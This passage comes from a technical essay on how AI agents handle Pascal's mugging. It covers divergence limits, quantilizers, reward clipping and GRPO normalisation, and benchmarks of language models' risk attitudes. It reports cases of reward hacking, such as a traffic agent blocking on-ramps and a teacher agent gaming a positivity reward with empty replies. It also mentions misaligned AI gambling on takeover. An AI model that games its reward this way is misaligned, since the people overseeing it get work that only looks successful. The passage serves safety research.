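$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right)^2.$$

If the divergence may not exceed $B$, the same division into paying and not paying gives

$$x\le x_0+\sqrt{B\,x_0(1-x_0)}.$$

With $B=0.1$ and a default of $10^{-6}$, the agent pays at most 0.03% of the time. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives a limit on expected cost:

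$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]+\sqrt{B\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(c)}.$$

This rules out the heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table. As their KL divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.00004 nats, their chi-squared divergence rises from about $10^8$ to $10^{12}$. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could not adopt them either, since they make some outcomes at least 10 billion times as likely as under the default policy.

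| Limit | Pays at most, default $10^{-6}$ | Pays at most, default $10^{-12}$ | Limits expected cost if the default's cost has |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.47% | a light tail |
| Chi-squared, 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.00003% | a finite variance |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | a finite average |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee true performance. They assume that the proxy reward the agent optimises has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward under the default policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their default averages. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. A policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

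$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.1, any proxy gain above 0.19 standard deviations guarantees a true gain.

A mugger can undermine this guarantee with a false promise. If the agent counts the promise in its proxy reward, the proxy has an enormous error for one rare action. As $L$ grows, this error dominates the proxy's variance, and the correlation falls to about zero or below. The probability of paying is still capped, but the theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

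Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on the divergence, not hard limits. The difference matters for the standard offer because, with a weight of 1 on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, an agent whose default probability of paying is $10^{-6}$ pays every time once $L$ reaches about $10^{15}$.

The experiments covered simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld, plus a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

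| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
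| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent learned to block motorway on-ramps, which raised the average speed of the cars already on the motorway. Penalising departures from the default policy helped in most cases, but the choice of divergence usually mattered less than whether it compared actions or state visits. In the insulin task, penalising differences in how often the agent visited each state worked much better than penalising differences in its actions alone. Slightly smaller doses barely changed the distribution of actions, but over time they moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

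### Repeated offers and long plans

A limit that applies to each decision separately weakens as decisions accumulate. A quantilizer that pays one offer in 10,000 and receives 10,000 independent offers pays at least once with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx63\%.$$

Its default policy has only a 1% chance of paying at least once. An agent with a 1.2% ceiling reaches an even chance of having paid after 58 offers.

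If each payment loses 1 unit, the quantilizer still loses only 1 unit on average over the 10,000 offers. The accumulation is more serious when a single payment is catastrophic, or when many small steps lead to one large harm. Suppose a mugger's scheme needs ten steps, and the default policy takes each with a probability of 10%, so it completes the scheme once in 10 billion attempts. If a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ ranks actions separately at each step, the mugger's step fills its whole top 1% each time, so it takes every step and always completes the scheme.

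The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to whole plans. A quantilizer that samples complete plans from the default carries out the ten-step scheme with a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. The designer can also cap the total KL divergence over the agent's lifetime, because the divergences of successive decisions add up. With a cap of 0.1 nats for all 10,000 offers, the chance that the agent ever pays stays below about 8%.

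Limits on whole plans are harder to apply because the designer needs a default distribution over complete plans and the agent has to evaluate those plans. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Quantilizing or imitating

A quantilizer takes its best-ranked actions more often than the default does, so it may also do more harm. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when the extra risk is justified. He divides performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The default policy comes from human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward is at least $-k$. For example, $k$ is small when human drivers rarely cause accidents, even if nobody told the agent about accidents.

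The best strategy depends on what the implicit reward can be:

- If it is never positive, a quantilizer's performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$. For a suitable $q$, this is the best guarantee available. The result also holds, with an extra term, if the implicit reward has a positive upper limit.
- If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either maximising the explicit reward or imitating the demonstrations gives a better guarantee.
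- If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

When the implicit reward is never positive, quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the explicit reward by more than $k(1/q-1)$. The gain has to exceed $k$ at $q=0.5$ and $99k$ at $q=0.01$.

If the mugger in the standard offer is lying, paying has an explicit reward of $pL-1$ and an implicit reward of $-pL$. If the default policy pays with probability $10^{-6}$, then $k$ is $10^{-6}pL$. At $q=0.01$, the quantilizer pays with probability $10^{-4}$, so its expected explicit reward is $10^{-4}(pL-1)$. Subtracting $k/q$ gives a guaranteed minimum of $-10^{-4}$, which exactly matches the quantilizer's expected loss of $10^{-4}$ per offer, however large $L$ is. Imitating the default policy loses only $10^{-6}$ per offer on average.

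Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards, using 380 to 3,835 recorded plays of each. In Mountain Car, for example, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its explicit reward was how far right it was. Agents trained to maximise the explicit reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the true score. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat imitation in Hopper, a walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball. The quantilizers had to learn the top fraction from recordings, which introduces errors that the theory leaves out.

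Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Their quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states have a reward of at least $\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the states is corrupt, the agent picks an uncorrupted one with probability at least $1-f/(1-\delta)$. Setting $\delta=1-\sqrt f$ then gives an average true reward of at least

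$$(1-\sqrt f)^2.$$

With 0.1% of states corrupt, the agent falls short of the maximum by at most about 0.06.

They tested this on a 25-tile grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four other tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One good tile | Two | Four |
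|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because each agent settled on one tile. An agent that settled on the corrupt tile stayed there for good. The false reward was only 0.1 above the genuine ones, so the experiment tests robustness to a wrong reward but not to an enormous one.

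### Choosing the default policy

The safety of a hard limit depends on the default policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a policy could reweight its default only within fixed bounds. The default had a true reward of 0.31. Optimising one flawed reward within the bounds raised the true reward to 0.60, but optimising another lowered it to 0.04, because a badly misjudged output was already easy to reach from the default.

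Whether an agent passes the evidence test also depends on the default. If the default probability of paying is $10^{-6}$ for every offer, the quantilizer pays once in 10,000 offers, even when it has good evidence for a payoff of a million. Suppose instead that the default is to pay strangers with fantastic stories one time in a million but accept well-supported offers half the time. The quantilizer then pays the mugger once in 10,000 offers and always accepts the well-supported ones, so it passes the promise, threat and evidence tests. With only a KL penalty, a large enough payoff would overcome this default. The hard limit works here only because the default probabilities already differ between the two kinds of offer.

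Training a model to imitate sensible people can fail to produce such a default, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An imitator that has never seen people in a particular situation can't be sure what they would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can then make those actions much more likely while only modestly increasing its KL divergence from the imitator.

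The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. For every program that models people's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program starts with at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Data from before the event can't tell the two apart, so the agent can switch to reward-seeking behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and it does so extremely slowly.

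A mugging can easily be such an event. "The first threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people" is a short description, but an imitator may have no examples of how people respond to such a threat. The imitator could then be much more likely to pay than the people it imitates.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with the language model Mixtral, which served both as the default policy and as a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty on each token, but had trouble setting its strength. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, and a strong one prevented learning, so they switched to a hard limit on total KL divergence over the whole conversation.

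With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence from the default policy came at the start, because after several empty replies Mixtral, the default, also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty replies only part of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained empty replies at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

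Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of people and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If three models put the probability of paying the mugger at 10%, 0.1% and 0.0001%, the imitator uses 0.0001%. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the set contains an accurate model, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The ideal version is too demanding to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

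## Rare and very large rewards in trained agents

The agents described so far start with a credence and a payoff and work out how to act. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually gets neither number. It acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards, so an extreme payoff can affect its training only if the agent receives it.

### Payoffs too rare to learn from

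Suppose an agent in training pays a billion muggers, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. It has a 0.1% chance of ever receiving the payoff. Otherwise it loses 1 unit a billion times and learns to refuse, whatever the size of $L$. It would have to pay about 690 billion times for an even chance of seeing one payoff. An agent that pays only one mugger in a million would need about 690 quadrillion offers for the same chance.

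This protection lasts only until the agent receives the payoff. With $L=10^{14}$, paying is worth 99 units on average, but an agent that received the payoff once in its first billion payments would estimate the value at 99,999. An agent that plans with a model of the world also lacks this protection, because the model can assign a probability to something the agent has never experienced.

Learning from recent results gives rare events even less weight. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had language models make repeated choices with feedback. Like people, the models underweighted rare events, but the models did so because they relied heavily on the latest outcomes. If a gamble has a 5% chance of a prize, an agent that judges it by its last ten results will see no prize among them about 60% of the time.

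A rare, large reward can also disrupt what a neural network has already learned. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, trained a small network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones. Every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a low learning rate, which limited the damage from the large example but meant the network barely improved on the other numbers. Designers therefore often process rewards before the agent learns from them.

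### Clipping, rescaling and compression

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games in 2015, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In the standard offer, a clipped agent that receives the cost and payoff as one reward gets −1 if the mugger is lying and 1 if the mugger is honest, even if the payoff is $10^{14}$. If the mugger is honest with probability $p$, paying is worth $-1+2p$ on average, so the agent refuses when $p$ is below 1/2. A threat can lower the value of refusing by at most $p$, so the agent resists threats too.

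In the evidence test, though, the agent is indifferent. An even chance of gaining a million or losing 1 unit has a clipped average of 0, the same as refusing. The agent also can't tell $10^{12}$ units of damage from 1 unit. It would accept the million if the mugger paid it as a million separate rewards of 1, because clipping applies to each reward and not to their sum. (With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that van Hasselt and colleagues used, that stream is worth just under 100 units.)

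Clipping rewards changed what agents preferred. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Overall scores were still good because collecting many rewards of any size is a sensible strategy in most Atari games.

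Pop-Art, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed instead, keeps the full rewards but rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict. It tracks a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those targets, giving each new target $Y$ a weight $\beta$. If every earlier target was 0, the new mean is $\beta Y$, the new standard deviation is $Y\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$, and the rescaled target is

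$$\frac{Y-\beta Y}{Y\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that rescaled targets have an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the original target. For $\beta=10^{-4}$, the limit is just under 100.

This bound limits sudden changes to the network, but not how much the agent can come to value a reward. Pop-Art converts each prediction back into the original units, so an agent that keeps receiving a large reward eventually learns its full value. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it went for the valuable mothership but scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Across 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32. The median score rose by 0.4% and the mean by 34%.

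*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested single agents that had to learn a whole set of Atari games without reward clipping. The agents without Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the games. Another approach, a squashing function that shrinks large values, became the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

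DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), uses a compressed scale called symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1).$$

A reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a reward of a million becomes 13.8. Averaging on this scale would make an agent very cautious. An even chance of a million or nothing would average 6.9, which converts back to 999 instead of the ordinary average of 500,000.

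DreamerV3 avoids this distortion. For uncertain quantities such as rewards, its network predicts a probability for each of a series of bins, then averages the bins' values in the original units, weighted by probability. A rare, very large reward therefore counts at its full expected value, up to the value of the largest bin. The paper reports fast and robust learning across many kinds of task, and one reason it gives for using this approach instead of clipping is that it doesn't truncate large targets.

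### Group-normalised advantages

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward $R_i$. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response earns $R$ and the rest earn nothing, the mean is $R/N$ and the standard deviation is $R\sqrt{N-1}/N$, so the successful response has an advantage of

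$$\hat A=\frac{R-R/N}{R\sqrt{N-1}/N}=\sqrt{N-1}.$$

With $N=16$ this is about 3.9, whether $R$ is 1 or $10^{14}$. It is also the highest advantage any response in a group of 16 can have. The formula matches the Pop-Art bound with $\beta=1/N$.

A model that trains on the standard offer with real payoffs might initially pay half the time. In a typical group, the eight responses that pay lose 1 unit each and get an advantage of −1, while the eight that refuse get an advantage of 1. A mugger is honest in only about eight groups in a trillion, and the winning response then gets an advantage of 3.9. The model therefore learns to refuse, and neither unlimited training nor a larger $L$ would change that. It resists threats for the same reason.

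GRPO's resistance to very large rewards comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from encoding goals as probabilities. The KL penalty that developers often add to GRPO can be interpreted as inference, but it doesn't limit the effect of large rewards in this way.

The same division makes the model turn down some very good bets. When the model rarely pays, a group almost never contains more than one payment. If paying has a 40% chance of winning a million units, the payment has an advantage of 3.9 after a win and −3.9 after a loss. The average is −0.8, so training discourages a bet worth almost 400,000 units. At a credence of 1/2, as in the evidence test, the wins and losses cancel out and the model learns nothing. A model that already pays half the time learns to accept both bets, because most of its groups contain several wins.

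*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A response can therefore do well by often earning more than the others in its group, even if its rare failures are terrible. For example, a response might gain 1 unit 99% of the time and cause $10^{12}$ units of damage the other 1%. In a group of 16 where the other responses earn nothing, its average advantage is about 3.8, so training encourages it despite an expected loss of about 10 billion units.

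Normalisation can also distort an agent's credences. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that it makes models overconfident when they learn to forecast uncertain events. For example, a model's forecasts might be scattered around 90% for an event that has a 90% chance. Under squared-error scoring, a forecast slightly above 90% gains a little if the event happens and loses nine times as much if it doesn't, so the gains and losses cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The gains then outweigh the losses because the event usually happens, and the forecasts drift towards certainty. Training a model this way would also push a credence of $10^{-12}$ towards zero.

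Some variants of GRPO remove the limit on large rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to prompts the model almost always gets right or wrong. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Dr. GRPO therefore drops the division. RLOO, a related method, compares each reward with the average of the others, and *Reinforcement Learning* shows that this gives the same advantage as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises across each batch of prompts rather than within each group.

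The table gives the advantage of a single reward $R$ when all other rewards are zero. Groups contain 16 responses, and the REINFORCE++ batch contains 1,024.

| Method | $R=1$ | $R=10^6$ | $R=10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | 940,000 | $9.4\times10^{13}$ |
| RLOO | 1 | $10^6$ | $10^{14}$ |

Another common safeguard, gradient clipping, caps the overall size of each update to the network. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists it among the standard choices. Clipping would stop Dr. GRPO from taking an enormous step after an enormous reward, but that one reward would still determine almost the whole direction of the step.

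### Payoffs that exist only in a prompt

A mugger who talks to a trained model doesn't change its rewards. For example, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) added promises of tips between $1 and $1,000 to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The tips weren't part of the models' training rewards, so the promises could affect their answers only as text in the prompt.

The limits above don't apply to such a claim. A model may never have encountered a one-in-a-trillion event in training, but a prompt can describe one, and if the model has learned to multiply payoffs by probabilities, it can do so for any numbers in the prompt.

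In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected payout. The models, released between December 2024 and April 2026, included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each answered 10 times at a sampling temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7. Twenty-six models gave a finite answer at 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at 0, with a median of $20.

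These answers seem to show resistance to tiny chances of huge prizes. Each possible toss adds $1 to the game's expected payout, so an agent would bid $10 if it counted only the first ten tosses, ignoring anything less likely than about one in a thousand.

When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected payout of $21, at a temperature of 0.7 all but two of the 28 models bid exactly that amount. These models were willing to pay the full expected value of prizes of up to about a million dollars, with a chance of around one in a million. The low bids in the original game may therefore reflect a learned sense of what counts as a reasonable answer. Asking the models to imagine being human left 86 of 140 bids unchanged and lowered only 32.

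### Newer models and larger stakes

Newer models seem to calculate expected values more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. GPT-4.1 was risk-averse, while GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Older models moved closer to neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the options together, which suggests that they calculated the expected value when the format made that easy.

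With larger sums, the model's choices became somewhat cautious again. In one experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far below that value a guaranteed payment could fall before the model chose the gamble.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
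| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral at every scale.

Even bets like these can't show how a model would treat a mugger. If Claude Opus 5 discounted every gamble by 15%, it would pay the mugger in the standard offer once $L$ passed $1.2\times10^{12}$. But logarithmic utility would produce a similar discount of 13% on the same gamble, and an agent with that utility and $100,000 in savings would give the mugger a dollar only if promised a sum about 4 million digits long. Mikaelson and colleagues say future work should study very unlikely, extreme payoffs.

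Other researchers have tried to train models to be cautious about enormous stakes. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that a cautious but misaligned AI would accept a modest payment it would likely receive instead of gambling on a takeover. But developers can safely train this caution only on small sums.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2% of the astronomical cases. Training on worked examples raised the rate to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other Qwen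 models, Gemma and Llama, but don't consider the caution reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

Their training target was the utility function $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$, with $x$ in dollars, which is bounded above but not below. An agent that learned it perfectly would refuse every promise in the standard offer, but would pay a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing about $2,300. Risk-averse control as inference has the same weakness to threats.

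Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, taught two Qwen and two Gemma models the same target through a written description of a cautious character. The training contained no menus of options with numerical probabilities, but the results on the main tests, which included astronomical stakes, were competitive with those from training on such menus. The general statement "I am risk-averse" worked better than instructions for particular situations. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every test that checked for the right degree of risk aversion.

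The benchmark's gambles aren't necessarily Pascal's muggings, though. One medium-stakes example offers a choice between an 86% chance of $28,000 and a 78% chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. Under the target utility, the loss is so bad that the prizes hardly matter, so the agent should choose the option with the smaller chance of losing. A model can get this answer right without having learned anything about one-in-a-trillion promises of huge rewards.

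### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have given planning-as-inference agents and expected-utility maximizers the same extreme offers. Simulating ideal versions of them would only check the algebra, so a useful experiment would test agents that have learned from examples.

Researchers could train identical networks to imitate a maximizer, an exact conditioner, a KL-penalised agent and a quantilizer, with the same default policy wherever one is needed. The credence $p$ and payoff $L$ would be inputs to the network, because no training run could sample a one-in-a-trillion event. Training would use moderate probabilities and small payoffs. The test would vary $p$ and $L$ separately, far outside those ranges, in both promises and threats.

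If the agents have learned their rules, the payoff needed to keep them paying as $p$ falls should rise steeply for the maximizer and only slightly for the exact conditioner. The quantilizer's probability of paying should level off. The evidence test would identify any network that had only learned to refuse.

A second experiment could fine-tune two copies of one language model on the same real gambles, one with GRPO and the other with Dr. GRPO, and then present the standard offer to both in a prompt. The wording should vary, since the model's training data will include Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions. If both copies began accepting the offer at the same claimed payoff, the cap on GRPO's training rewards would have given no protection against a payoff that exists only in the prompt.

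## Giving an expected-utility maximizer the same protection

An expected-utility maximizer gives in to the standard offer only if its designer builds in no defences. The designer can bound its utility, make its credence in the offer fall as the claimed stakes rise, have it ignore very small probabilities, or have it consider rival offers that would reward a refusal. Some of the inference agents that resist the offer already rely on one of these defences.

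### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling and a floor. Suppose no outcome can count as more than 1,000 units better than refusing. The promise in the standard offer is then worth at most $10^{-12}\times1{,}000=10^{-9}$ units, so the maximizer refuses to give up 1 unit for it. A floor of −1,000 gives the same protection against threats. The agent also passes the evidence test, because it counts a payoff of a million as 1,000, so an even chance of that payoff is still worth 500.

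The main objection concerns agents that are already close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring an agent very close to it, and compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent chooses the first bet because avoiding the extra second of misery matters more to it than having $10^{70}$ times as many happy years.

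A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on distant events. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the records are right, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. An agent might therefore pass up a benefit to everyone alive in favor of one that helps only a few people, and only if the unlikely conspiracy theory is true.

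A designer can avoid this dependence by measuring utility from the result of refusing, as the 1,000-unit ceiling does, although Beckstead and Thomas think that counting only the difference one makes has its own problems. The designer can also raise the ceiling, since any ceiling below $10^{12}$ units still defeats the standard offer. A ceiling of a billion units would leave most decisions unchanged, and the result in the coin example would recur only at larger stakes.

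In *Bounding the Long Tail*, a paper on protecting AI agents from such offers, Razdan objects that a bound chosen to solve a puzzle is ad hoc. An agent built to make paperclips, for example, has no natural point at which another paperclip stops counting. The objection is fair if the question is what someone values, but a designer choosing a utility function may reasonably choose one for its safety.

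### Credence that falls with the stakes

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal had no reason to doubt larger claims more when he changed his formula, but the economist Robin Hanson proposed one. If a few people's choices decide the fate of $N$ others, a randomly chosen person has roughly a $1/N$ chance of being one of the few. Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in credence a leverage penalty.

The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save $N$ lives for 5 dollars, and the agent's credence is exactly $1/N$. The offer's expected value is then one life, so the maximizer would pay. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 40 bits to specify and each unit of payoff counts as one person, the credence is about $10^{-12}/L$. The offer is then worth about $10^{-12}$ units at every $L$, so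 the maximizer always refuses.

The main objection is that no evidence could ever persuade such an agent, as with the person who still refused after the mugger tore open the sky. Yudkowsky found a partial reply. If the sight is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, it raises a credence of $1/N$ to $10^9/N$. The offer is then worth a billion lives in expectation, whatever $N$ is, so the agent pays. The agent has responded to the evidence but is still almost certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. He would prefer an agent that reconsiders its original credence when something so improbable happens, though he concedes that this idea is not fully specified.

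This reply also helps with Branwen's worry about global warming. Yudkowsky imagines that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for $10^{80}$ centuries of future life. The prior probability of being in that position is around $10^{-68}$, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Seeing an ordinary room on Earth, if taken at face value, provides far more evidence than that, because almost nobody else in such a universe would see one.

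Bostrom's mugger poses a different difficulty because he promises happy days only to Pascal. Yudkowsky's version can cover this case by counting events instead of people. Few events can each determine the outcomes of a vast number of others, so Pascal should doubt that tonight's decision is one of them.

A KL-penalised agent with the same beliefs is equally safe, since it also responds to $pL$. An exact conditioner gains almost no protection. With an even default and a credence of $10^{-12}/L$, it becomes as likely to pay as to refuse when the stakes reach about 32 units, compared with 28 before. Only a credence that fell exponentially with $L$ would protect it.

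### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another defence is to treat any outcome below some probability as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas point out that which outcomes the agent ignores then depends on how finely it divides them. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a huge number of slightly different decades, each with a tiny probability, and an agent that lists them separately would ignore them all.

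They repair the rule with tail discounting, which orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends, each up to a total probability of $\varepsilon$, except to break ties. With $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, the agent ignores the payoff in the standard offer, whether it is a promise or a threat, and so refuses both. It still pays when its credence is 1/2.

Razdan proposes setting the threshold at the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, for example because of a hardware fault or corrupted software. He suggests this probability might be $10^{-10}$ or less for a well-designed system. He argues that if the mugger's story is less likely than such a failure, a failure will always be the better explanation of any evidence for the story.

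That argument goes too far. Any exact sequence of 40 coin flips has a prior probability of about $10^{-12}$, yet someone who watches the flips can be nearly certain of the result. A fault could have produced any of a trillion sequences, so it is a poor explanation for this one. The threshold also fails to protect an agent that is too reliable, since an agent with a $10^{-13}$ chance of failure gives the standard offer full weight.

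Beckstead and Thomas's main objection is that creating $10^{80}$ lives with a probability just below the threshold ranks no higher than creating one life with a probability just above it. The agent also still accepts some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any certain payoff, the agent prefers a large enough payoff with a probability of 0.000011.

Small risks can also add up. A comment on *Anti-Pascaline agent*, a post proposing a version of this rule, describes a self-driving car that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. If the car runs a risk just under that each time it overtakes, it has about a 63% chance of an accident over 10,000 attempts. The agent in the post avoids this by choosing a policy for all its future decisions at once. For example, it turns down a single coupon that pays with probability $0.75\varepsilon$, but if it expects two such offers, it buys both, because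 its chance of winning at least once is about $1.5\varepsilon$, which is above $\varepsilon$.

Combining risks in this way also helps the mugger. If an agent with $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ expects to meet 101 independent muggers, each honest with probability $10^{-12}$, its chance of meeting an honest one is $1.01\times10^{-10}$. That is above the threshold, so the agent will pay all of them if they promise enough.

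Another commenter objected that refusing to give up 1 unit for a small chance of an outcome means the outcome is not worth that much, so the designer should change the utility function instead. The post's author replied that some people believe in unbounded utility and still don't want to be muggable. The rule lets them keep their utility function except at the extremes, where probability determines the bound.

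### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan don't change the maximizer's rule or its utilities. In their dialogue, a stranger tells Pascal that one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's own story. By talking about the rewards for paying, the mugger drew attention away from equally strange rewards for refusing. Once Pascal counts both, they cancel, so he keeps his wallet.

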